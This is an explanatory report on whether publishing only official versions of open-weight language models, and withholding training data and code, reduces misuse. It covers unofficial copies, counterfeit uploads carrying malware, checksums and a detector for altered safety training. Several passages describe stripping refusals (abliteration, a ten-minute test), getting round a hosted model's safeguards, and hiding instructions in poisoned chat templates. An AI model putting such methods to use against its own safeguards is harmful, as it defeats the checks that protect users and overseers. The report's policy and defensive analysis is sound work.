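# Do official-only releases make open-weight language models safer?

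## What an official release includes and leaves out

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting one fragment at a time. Most people use one through a website or an app, while the model stays on its developer's servers. With an open-weight model, the developer lets anyone download the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and run the model on their own hardware. Some developers of open-weight models publish only their own official version and keep the training data and training code private, partly, they say, to promote responsible use. Critics answer that anyone can copy and alter downloaded weights, so official status restrains only people who choose to respect it.

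### The parts of a model

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training. The developer's software repeatedly feeds text through the model, compares the predicted next fragment with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly towards the right answer. Ergo, a model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, study its inner workings and change it. They also need software that loads the weights and does the arithmetic, but that software is free and separate from the training code.

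Training data is the text a model learned from, which for a large model runs to trillions of fragments. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) names two kinds of research that need this data: tracing how its biases carry over into the model, and checking whether test questions slipped into the training set and inflated the model's scores. The data also helps people build other models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Pile, a public dataset of 1,346 gigabytes that was used in many later datasets and models, including Meta's LLaMA.

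Training code is the set of programs used to train a model. A well-funded group with both the code and the data can repeat the training or vary it. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 series would cost around $6 million at early-2024 prices. Solaiman and colleagues observe that keeping code secret can stop a malicious group from reproducing a system, but also stops scientists from doing so.

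Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, on a small dataset, to change what it does. Someone might fine-tune a model on text in a language that the developer neglected. This requires the weights and the new dataset, but not the original training data. In a 2024 report on models with widely available weights, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted that such customisation needs much less knowledge, money and computing power than training from scratch. Fine-tuning the biggest models can still take a lot of memory. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, requires 3.25 terabytes, according to Solaiman and colleagues, although methods that adjust only a small part of a model need less.

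Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves most of the underlying ability in place. Its results are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so a person who can fine-tune the weights can try to train the refusals away. Removing data before training targets the ability itself. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, left cybersecurity data out of the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The released version solves 81% of the problems on a hard cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

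A developer that offers hosted access, meaning use of the model on its own servers, can also monitor requests, limit their number and block a user at any time. It has none of these controls once the weights are running on somebody else's machine, and it does not see what people ask the model there.

### Two measures that often come together

NTIA describes openness as a spectrum. A developer can release weights, code, data and documentation separately, to everyone or only to vetted researchers, all at once or in stages, with or without licence terms. Talk of "official releases" usually bundles two choices on that spectrum:

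- **Measure (a)** is to publish only the developer's own version, through a channel that the developer controls and with its terms attached.
- **Measure (b)** is to withhold the training data and the training code.

A developer can adopt either without the other, as three current releases show.

| Release | Weights | Training data and code | Measures in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), hosted only | Withheld | Withheld | (b); (a) does not arise, since the public has no weights to copy |
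| Ergo (Amazon), weights only | Published | Withheld | (a) and (b) |
| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), fully open | Published | Published | (a) |

The terms for these releases are easy to confuse. Amazon (2026) calls Ergo "a fully open-weights model", which is a smaller claim than "fully open", the term for a model whose developer also publishes its training data and code. A model's release type can also change. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only as a hosted service from 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November.

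Measure (a) does not forbid unofficial copies. Ergo's licence lets users modify and redistribute the model, even commercially, as long as they follow Amazon's acceptable use policy. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German guide to the licence, calls it generous but not open source. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro also allows redistribution, though according to Metro Libre, large companies that sell access to the model must sign a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name.

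### Four kinds of unofficial copy

"Unofficial copy" covers anything that someone other than the developer publishes, and the worry depends on which sort of copy it is.

A **mirror** is an exact copy of the official files stored elsewhere. It behaves the same as the official version, so the only concern is the developer's loss of control. Mirrors stay up even if the developer withdraws a version or tightens its terms. NTIA points out that people can share downloaded weights with one another outside the main platforms. The French company Mistral AI officially released its Mixtral 8x7B model this way, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

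A **converted copy** is a version of a model compressed or reformatted for ordinary hardware, with no intended change in behaviour. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each and about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Compression can reduce performance somewhat, and the developer may not have tested the result. Developers can reduce demand for copies made by others by compressing the model themselves. Amazon published Ergo at three levels of precision, as Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports, and made the most compressed one the default.

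An **altered model** is a copy whose behaviour someone has deliberately changed. Many alterations are harmless or useful, like the added language above. The worry is that someone with the skill to remove a model's refusals can post the result, and everyone who downloads it gets the altered behaviour without needing that skill.

A **counterfeit** is a copy that its publisher passes off as the official version. The worry is that people download it believing it comes from the developer, when the files might contain a hidden change in behaviour or malicious software unrelated to language models. An openly labelled altered model deceives nobody, but it can be far more dangerous to the public than a counterfeit.

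### What "effective" means

Someone can misuse an official release, and that alone does not show that official-only publication failed. The misuse might have been worse without it. Kapoor and colleagues built a framework for this kind of problem around marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what society already faces. An analyst following it goes through six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
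2. Establish how much of the harm already occurs without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also worked through two cases themselves, and judged the marginal risk of open models low in early 2024 for software that finds security flaws automatically. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because people could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and developers could not enforce any guardrail.

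Their main comparison sets open models against closed models and older technology, and NTIA's report does likewise. That comparison suits the question of whether to publish weights at all. It does not suit measures (a) and (b), which both take published weights for granted. Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines, including hypothetical ones, and each measure needs its own. Write M for the amount of misuse that follows from a release, including harm to people whom a counterfeit deceives. Then:

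Effect of (a) = M(weights with no official channel or terms) − M(the same weights with an official channel and terms)

Effect of (b) = M(weights, data and code) − M(the same weights alone)

A positive number means that the measure reduces misuse. Misuse that would happen either way appears in both terms and cancels out. A list of harms from open-weight models, however long or serious, therefore can't show by itself whether either measure reduces misuse, and neither can an absence of recorded harms.

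Neither baseline is easy to observe. Something close to the baseline for (a) occurred in March 2023, when the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, meant for approved researchers, leaked online and circulated without a public official version. But nobody ran the same model through both conditions, so most of the available evidence on (a) and (b) is indirect.

### Four kinds of user

The framework's first step is to identify the actor. This matters a great deal for these measures, because an average over all users could hide a strong effect on some and no effect on others.

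The **casual user** wants a model that works and takes whichever copy is easiest to find. Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large for a home computer even after compression, so this person runs a smaller model, often a converted copy. But smaller models improve quickly. *Open-weight models*, a collection by the AI research institute Epoch AI, reported in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics chips match the best systems within a year.

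A business that deploys a model can be identified, usually has a lawyer, and can lose money by breaching a licence. Licence terms may therefore bind it even if nobody could enforce them against an anonymous individual.

The **determined misuser** has a harmful purpose and will spend effort on it. Kapoor and colleagues observe that such people can easily ignore restrictions on use. A measure against determined misusers should therefore be judged by whether it makes the harmful version harder to obtain or build.

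The **victim of a counterfeit** meant to use the official version but got an imitation. This person doesn't intend any misuse and needs a reliable way to identify the developer's files.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

These distinctions matter more because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. If the gap were several years, the most dangerous abilities would stay on servers that developers can monitor. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates the gap by taking the best open-weight model's score on a common index and finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

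The lag is probably longer than 93 days. Using its own index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Tom's Hardware reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag of Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, could grow to nine months as the United States tightens access to chips. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

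For misuse, the gap in particular skills matters more than the average gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that lag for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026. Despite this lag, in an experiment Epoch AI published the same month, GLM-5.3 used public security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. This research demonstration is not evidence of criminal use. However, the low estimate that Kapoor and colleagues gave for automated flaw-finding in 2024 was for much weaker models, and it would need new evidence to hold today.

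Because the gap is short, each new release also calls for a separate decision. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds what models with published weights already make possible, because developers cannot take those weights back. A restriction is therefore most useful for a model that nobody has yet been able to download.

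## The case for relying on official releases

The main argument for relying on official releases is that the developer has typically tested the weights, described what they are for and attached terms of use. Anyone who takes the official files benefits from that work with no extra effort. Developers who make this case have argued for openness with guidance. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, it allowed research and commercial use "to encourage responsible AI innovation", and it expected outside contributors to make the models better and safer. *GPT-SW3* (Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, 2023) describes the staged release of a Scandinavian language model as "a compromise between openness and caution". Neither developer, in explaining its release, claimed that secrecy about training data or code made the model safer. Their reasons support measure (a), publishing an official version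 with terms attached, and would apply equally to a fully open model.

### What a release can do for each kind of user

Safety testing before an official release matters most to casual users, who run the model as downloaded. Before releasing Llama 2, Meta had more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, try to provoke harmful answers from it, and used their findings to train it further. Over several rounds, the number of times per hour that each person succeeded fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

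The protection an official release gives by default varies a great deal between models. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, put the same 20 harmful requests to 14 small models. Google's official Gemma 2 9B complied with 5% of them, while a copy altered to remove its refusals complied with all of them. Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B complied with 57%, and an altered version with 93%. An official Mistral model complied with 95%. A test of 20 requests is coarse, but that can't explain differences this large. A casual user gets much more protection from the official Gemma than from the official Mistral model, which gives almost none. Some official releases come without published safety tests, so their users can't tell how much protection they have.

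Documentation influences the people who read it, who are often businesses. Developers usually put it in a model card, a page describing a model's purpose, tests and limits. Meta told people who used Llama 2 without its safety training to take extra care, and warned that its testers had worked only in English. A company planning an assistant in Polish could learn from that warning that it had to run its own tests. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lists what developers must tell businesses that build on their models, including the intended tasks, the acceptable use policy and the sources of the training data. But the law exempts many open-source models from this duty, so documenting those remains voluntary.

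Terms of use, such as the licence and acceptable use policy that Meta required Llama 2 users to accept, also mainly influence businesses. A company has more to lose from a breach than an anonymous misuser does, and its customers may ask whether it complies. How often people who republish models follow the terms is an empirical question.

Licence terms can also add to a developer's legal duties. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) accepts safety-related restrictions in an open-source licence if they are proportionate and don't discriminate unfairly. It does not accept a research-only limit, or a requirement that users above a certain size get a separate licence. Moonshot's separate agreement for large companies that sell access to Kimi K3.1 Pro appears not to meet these conditions. A developer whose licence doesn't meet them loses the exemption from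 some documentation duties, if its model was otherwise eligible.

When a model has a named developer, people know where to report problems. A business can report a flaw, and the victim of a counterfeit can alert both the developer and the website that hosts the files. The main host is Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model. Hosts can act quickly against malicious software. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an upload of 24 November 2026 that posed as a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 but contained a password stealer and no weights. Hugging Face disabled it and 12 related repositories the same day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Hugging Face has acted less consistently on models with dangerous capabilities. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports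 that the site removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and left plenty of others up.

Reports of flaws are most useful if somebody can issue a corrected version. Meta promised updated versions of Llama 2 as it worked on the remaining problems. A business that follows the official releases can test the new version and switch to it, and a casual user gets it with the next download. Someone determined to misuse the model has no reason to switch and may prefer the version with the flaw.

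### GPT-SW3 and the gated release

A gated release is the only one of these mechanisms that checks people before they download the weights. AI Sweden and the research institute RISE trained GPT-SW3 on about 320 billion tokens of text, mostly in Nordic languages, and built versions with up to 40 billion weights. They released it in two phases. At first, only organisations and individuals in the Nordic language-technology community could apply, and only for research. Staff reviewed the applications by hand and gave successful applicants the weights under a licence that restricted their use.

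Ekgren and colleagues wanted to use this phase to learn how the model behaved and where it failed, so they could better decide whether to open it to everyone. The phase lasted about six months and showed "no significant flaws or adversarial effects". They then published the weights under a slightly modified version of Apache 2, a permissive software licence, so anyone could modify, redistribute or sell the model.

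A gate like this can keep out a determined misuser if the reviewer recognises them as one. It also gives the developer time, because if a flaw turns up in the third month, it affects only a few copies and the developer can contact the people who hold them. But the good result from the first phase came from researchers the developers had vetted, so it is some evidence about the model's ordinary faults and very little about what strangers with bad intentions would do with it. A gate also doesn't control what approved people do with their copies. The weights of the first LLaMA leaked even though Meta had vetted the researchers who received them.

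GPT-SW3's developers used the gate as a trial period, but a developer could also keep one permanently. The European Commission allows identity checks on people who download an open-source model, as long as the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. Under that rule, a release restricted to Nordic researchers would not count as open source, but one with a permanent identity check open to all nationalities could.

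### Who answers for an altered model

Official releases also create a party that the law can hold responsible. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. If a developer uploads its model to somebody else's website, the provider is the developer, not the website. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, test models, and order a provider to reduce a model's risks or recall the model.

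These powers apply to Meta, Amazon and Moonshot. They apply to someone who alters an official model only if that person also becomes a provider. The European Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

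A typical fine-tune comes nowhere near a third. For many language models, the Commission approximates training computation as

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of weights and D the number of text fragments in training. Fine-tuning leaves P unchanged, so the ratio between the two computations is simply the ratio between the two amounts of text. GPT-SW3 provides real numbers for this. Ekgren and colleagues trained the models on up to 372.2 billion fragments and then taught several of them to follow instructions, using 331,040 samples of at most 2,048 fragments each. That comes to about 0.68 billion fragments:

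0.68 billion / 372.2 billion ≈ 0.18%

A modifier would need about 124 billion fragments, over 180 times as many, to reach the threshold. That is consistent with *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the original computation. GPT-SW3 only illustrates the arithmetic here, since even its largest version falls slightly short of the 10²³ operations at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

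If modifiers cannot find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. On a conventional model with 405 billion weights, the higher limit allows further training on about 1.4 trillion fragments of text. Some methods of removing refusals hardly train the model. Abliteration, one of the most common, finds the direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to refusing and subtracts it from the weights.

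The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its test and describes the test as forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". So a business that removes the refusals from an official model probably won't take on a provider's duties as a result, although other laws may apply to what it does with the altered model. A hobbyist who posts the altered model for free is even less likely to have those duties, because the AI Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

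The Commission's threshold leaves some room for argument, because the underlying question is whether the model's systemic risk has changed significantly. Removing the refusals from a very capable model could change that risk significantly with almost no computing. The Commission calls the threshold indicative, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

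Other proposals focus on the alteration itself. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Hacker and Holweg proposed in 2025 to sort modifications by kind, treating minor fine-tuning as insubstantial and jailbreaking, which means getting round a model's refusals, as substantial. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, considers measuring how far a modified model's abilities or its answers to particular questions differ from the original's. Either approach could make the person who removed the refusals answerable for doing so, whereas under the current test accountability falls almost entirely on the developer of the official version.

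### Counterfeits and what the official channel adds

An official channel also lets people check which files come from the developer. This helps anyone who has been given a counterfeit, whatever the genuine model is like.

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal details in text. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the security company HiddenLayer found a counterfeit of it on 7 May among the most popular items on Hugging Face. The counterfeiter had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word. Users who followed the instructions ran a script that, on Windows, installed a program to steal data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the counterfeit reached first place on the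 site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought somebody had "almost certainly" inflated those figures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, so the number of real victims is unknown. The Hacker News also lists six repositories that carried a similar script, one of them under the name DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a wave of fake copies of Qwen2, a Chinese open-weight model, used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. One of the most popular fakes contained no language model.

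Such uploads seem to be rare. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that a scan of all 3,273,389 public models on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 found five malicious ones, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. The count covers only malicious models that were public that day and that the scan could detect, so it leaves out any the site had already removed, such as the fake Llama uploads of two days earlier.

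An official channel helps people who want the developer's own version of a model but cannot tell which upload it is. Two of the five malicious uploads in the same scan claimed to be "uncensored" models. People who downloaded those wanted something the official channel did not offer, so pointing them to the official files would not have kept them safe.

Most of these cases involved ordinary malicious software. The five uploads in the November scan also included poisoned chat templates. A chat template is a small file that formats a conversation for a model. Someone who tampers with it can add hidden instructions without changing the weights, so a user who checks only the weights would miss them.

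An official release also gives counterfeiters a well-known name to use. The fake Privacy Filter appeared within weeks of the real one and relied on OpenAI's reputation. This reduces the benefit somewhat, but without an official version, users would have nothing to check a suspicious copy against.

### What checksums and signatures prove

The simplest way to check a copy is with a checksum, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing even one weight changes the code. If the developer publishes the checksum on its own website, a user can download a copy from anywhere and confirm that it matches the original. A checksum from the same page as the copy offers little protection, because a counterfeiter can post the checksum of the counterfeit.

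A digital signature deals with this problem. The developer uses a secret key to sign the checksum, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed these exact files. The user still has to get the public key from a reliable source, and anyone who steals the secret key can sign anything.

Both methods prove where a file came from, or that nobody has changed it, but not that the model is safe to use. A developer could validly sign a model that complies with nearly every harmful request.

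These checks also work less well on converted copies. Messenger points out that checksums fail after compression or a change of format, because even a legitimate conversion changes the file. The person who made the conversion can sign the result, but the signature only identifies that person and doesn't show that they changed nothing else. Casual users often need converted copies, so they benefit least from these checks. A developer that publishes its own compressed versions, as Amazon does, can partly solve this by signing each one.

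### Detecting changed safety training

For copies that no checksum can verify, Messenger built a tool that examines what happens inside the model. It uses 16 pairs of prompts with similar wording but different intent. One pair asks how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. For each prompt, the tool records the activations, the numbers that the model computes in one of its middle layers. It averages these for the harmful prompts and again for the harmless ones, and draws a line from one average to the other. Then it measures how far apart the two groups lie along that line:

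separation = (harmful mean − harmless mean) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread within the groups. The tool does the same for two related concepts and uses the lowest of the three results. A model passes if its separation exceeds 3.5, and below 2.0 the tool reports that it found no safety training. A second check compares the line with the line from a known genuine copy of the same model. Their similarity must exceed 0.80, where 1 means that they point the same way, and the separation must have changed by less than 20%.

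To test the first check, Messenger set the thresholds using 13 of the 14 models, classified the remaining one, and repeated this for each model in turn. The tool got 10 of the 14 right, or 71%. The measurements were also imprecise. When Messenger recalculated the scores with different selections of the same prompts, the typical 95% range was 3.4 wide, more than twice the gap of 1.5 between the two thresholds.

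Two of the four errors were altered models that passed. One was the copy of Gemma that complied with every harmful request. Messenger relies on the second check to catch this model, but the evidence that it would is mixed. At the layer where the tool normally measures this model, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had moved by about 15%, both within the tool's limits. The similarity fell below 0.80 only at other layers. The other was an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B that complied with 97% of the harmful requests. Its activations looked normal in every respect, and Messenger concludes that neither check can detect this kind of fine-tuning.

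The tool also flagged the official Mistral model. The flag was justified in one sense, because the model complied with 95% of the requests, but a user who took it as a sign of tampering would have been mistaken.

Unlike a checksum, the tool can assess converted copies, because compressing the official Llama 3.1 8B changed the model's scores by at most 4.4%. A scan takes less than a minute on a data-centre chip, so it is a reasonable first screen for a business, which would still need to test how the model behaves.

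### What preventing careless harm is worth

Critics object that official channels mainly reach people who already mean well. Gated releases are a partial exception, but the objection is largely correct for the other mechanisms. Its importance depends on how much harm well-meaning people cause or allow.

Relying on official releases can reduce the risk of accidental deployment, which Messenger lists as a separate threat. This happens when a developer puts an altered model, or one that never had refusal training, into service without realising it. Suppose a company picks the wrong copy of Gemma 2 9B for a public chatbot. In Messenger's test, the official version complied with one harmful request in 20, while the wrong copy complied with all of them. The company means no harm, but some of its customers may, including people who lack the skill or hardware to run an altered model themselves. Using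 the official version would cut off their access to one.

Fine-tuning can cause the same problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, a paper whose title states its finding. For example, a company might unintentionally weaken a model's refusals by training it on customer letters. Starting from the official version does not prevent this, but documentation with instructions to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning could help.

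A little algebra shows what this is worth overall. Let C be the harm that careless or deceived users cause, suffer or let through, and D the harm from determined misusers. If an official channel prevents a share p of the first and q of the second, then

Effect of (a) = p · C + q · D

Critics argue that q is close to zero. Even if they are right, the measure still prevents p · C, which could be large for common harms such as stolen passwords, bad medical advice or a company chatbot that helps with fraud. For a harm that only a few skilled and motivated people would attempt, such as an attack on a power grid, D is almost the whole total, so an official channel with a small q would prevent very little of it. Messenger's results suggest that choosing the official version can make a big difference to a single careless user, but they don't give a value for p or C, which also depend on how many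 people pick the wrong copy and what happens when they do.

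## The case that control ends when the weights are downloaded

Critics who put q close to zero argue that a developer cannot control a file on someone else's computer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, often makes this case. Anthropic offers its Claude models only through hosted access. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Amodei argues that developers who release weights can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also warn that nobody can recall released models, though they credit them with enabling breakthrough research.

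Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone can copy the weights perfectly.
2. Anyone can run a copy in private.
3. Anyone can change a copy cheaply.
4. The developer can never recall a copy.
5. Therefore an official label cannot bind someone who chooses to ignore it.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true. A copy of a copy has the same checksum as the original, so the developer only has to serve the files once for them to spread. Their size slows the spread a little. The compressed Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 1.4 terabytes, which takes roughly three hours to transfer at one gigabit per second and 31 hours at a tenth of that speed.

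Running a copy in private is easy for small models and hard for the largest. To run Kimi K3.1 Pro, most people would have to rent memory from a cloud company, which knows who is paying and can close the account. This outside control may not last, because small models are improving quickly.

On the third premise, people can remove refusal training quickly and cheaply. The Financial Times did it to Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, in a May 2026 test reported in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the newspaper that this might once have taken "a more informed and persistent actor". Google called the problem a known challenge for all open models. But teaching a model something difficult that it never learned takes suitable data and much more computing. Researchers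 are also trying to build weights that resist alteration, which will weaken the third premise if they succeed.

The fourth premise holds for copies that people already have. A developer can delete its own files and ask other websites to do the same, which makes new downloads harder, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers. This permanence matters less for some harms than for others. Once a better open-weight model is available, an old copy adds little to what someone intent on misuse could do anyway.

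The conclusion follows as long as it isn't broadened. A licence still legally binds people who download the weights, but the developer has to find those who break it before it can enforce the licence.

### One release, week by week

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a small model called Alder on 1 March. A second company has an identical model, Birch, but offers it only on its own servers.

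In the first week, 10,000 people download Alder. Its developer knows roughly how many there are, and who they are if the release was gated, but not what they do next. Birch's developer can see every request, limit how many each customer makes and close accounts that look suspicious.

On 8 March, someone puts an exact mirror of Alder on a file-sharing network. The developer can ask an ordinary website to remove a mirror, but this network has no operator to ask. Nobody can mirror Birch without first stealing its weights.

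A week later, a volunteer compresses Alder so it can run on laptops. The compressed copy is popular, though nobody has checked whether it still refuses what the original refused. Alder's developer can test it and publish a better one, but can't make people switch. Birch's developer can compress Birch to save money, test the result before deploying it, and go back to the old version within minutes if something is wrong.

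On 22 March, somebody removes Alder's refusals and posts the altered model. Alder's developer can complain to the website that hosts it, and may have a legal claim if the licence forbids this. Birch's customers cannot edit its weights. They can look for wording that gets around its refusals, but Birch's developer may notice the attempts and can block the wording that works.

On 1 April, both companies discover that their models give dangerous medical advice in one language, and both fix the problem. Birch's users all get the correction with their next request. Alder's developer publishes version 1.1. If 6,000 of the 10,000 original holders install it, the other 4,000 still have the flaw, some because they never heard about the update and others because they preferred the old version. The altered model and the laptop copy also keep the flaw until the people who made them repeat their work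 with version 1.1.

### A recall in practice

In June 2026 Anthropic had to disable two real hosted models, as Birch's developer could. On 12 June the US Commerce Department required it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to the new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the order to an Amazon researcher's report of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, so it disabled both models for everyone.

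The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American institutions. Within 19 days, Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 from all its users and given them a changed version. Also in mid-June, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Z.ai could not have recalled GLM-5.2 in the same way, even if people had found flaws in it.

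Hosted control has limits, though. Someone got around Fable 5's safeguards before the government acted, and Anthropic replied that the same technique worked on models that had been on sale for months. A developer can only respond to misuse that it notices. Hosting also may not stop others from copying a model's abilities. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 through distillation, using a larger model to improve a smaller one.

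A recall also takes the model away from people who were using it well. At a G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned of economic damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. Businesses outside the United States may choose an open-weight model partly because it cannot be recalled.

### What the argument does not prove

The four premises show that a determined misuser can get past an official release, but not that the release makes no difference to anyone else. That would need a further premise, that everyone who might cause or allow harm would bother to get around the official version. A company that wants a customer-service chatbot has no reason to spend even ten minutes removing refusals, so it may well keep whatever safeguards came with the files.

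Such users matter because ordinary use can also cause harm. During the 2026 debate, Tech Policy Press published the argument that everyday use of open models, like that of closed ones, creates foreseeable risks, so the law should require developers to reduce them.

The Financial Times test does narrow the gap between these groups. If altering a model took a month, only committed people would do it. If it takes ten minutes, someone who is only mildly curious might, and anyone who finds an altered model online can simply download it. The premises don't establish how many people choose those copies, which is an empirical question.

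It is also hard to use irreversibility as an argument against measure (a), because people could copy, run, alter and keep the same weights just as easily if there were no official channel. The premises explain why q is small, but they give no reason to think that adding an official channel makes matters worse. They are mainly reasons not to publish a dangerous model's weights at all.

### The July 2026 letter

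The loss of control after download was the underlying issue in a public dispute in July 2026. After Kimi K3 came close to the performance of American models at much lower cost, officials in Washington considered restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the government not to restrict the technology, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) counted more than 50 technology companies behind the letter.

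Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a post published by Anthropic, Amodei denied ever seeking a ban and described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen some competition and give customers more control. He disagreed with its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

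Amodei's main example was biology. He argued that a capable model might help an attacker quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. Defenders could fare better in software, where they can sometimes publish a fix the same day. Amodei left open whether open models pose a greater risk. To find out, he wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

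He also argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". An official-only rule has the same weakness.

Both sides had commercial interests. Anthropic sells hosted access, and Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect large companies from competitors. The commercial interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't make the premises about copying any less true.

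### The people who need unofficial copies

A separate objection to relying on official copies is that many unofficial ones are useful. Few organisations can afford to train a large model. Most governments, universities and start-ups will instead build on open models and adapt them to local languages and legal systems, according to Just Security. For example, Lawfare reports that Rio de Janeiro's city government built its own model on Alibaba's Qwen.

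Converted copies matter to people with modest hardware, some of whom have reasons beyond cost to run a model themselves. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate professional uses of open models. A lawyer with confidential files may not want to send them to another company's servers.

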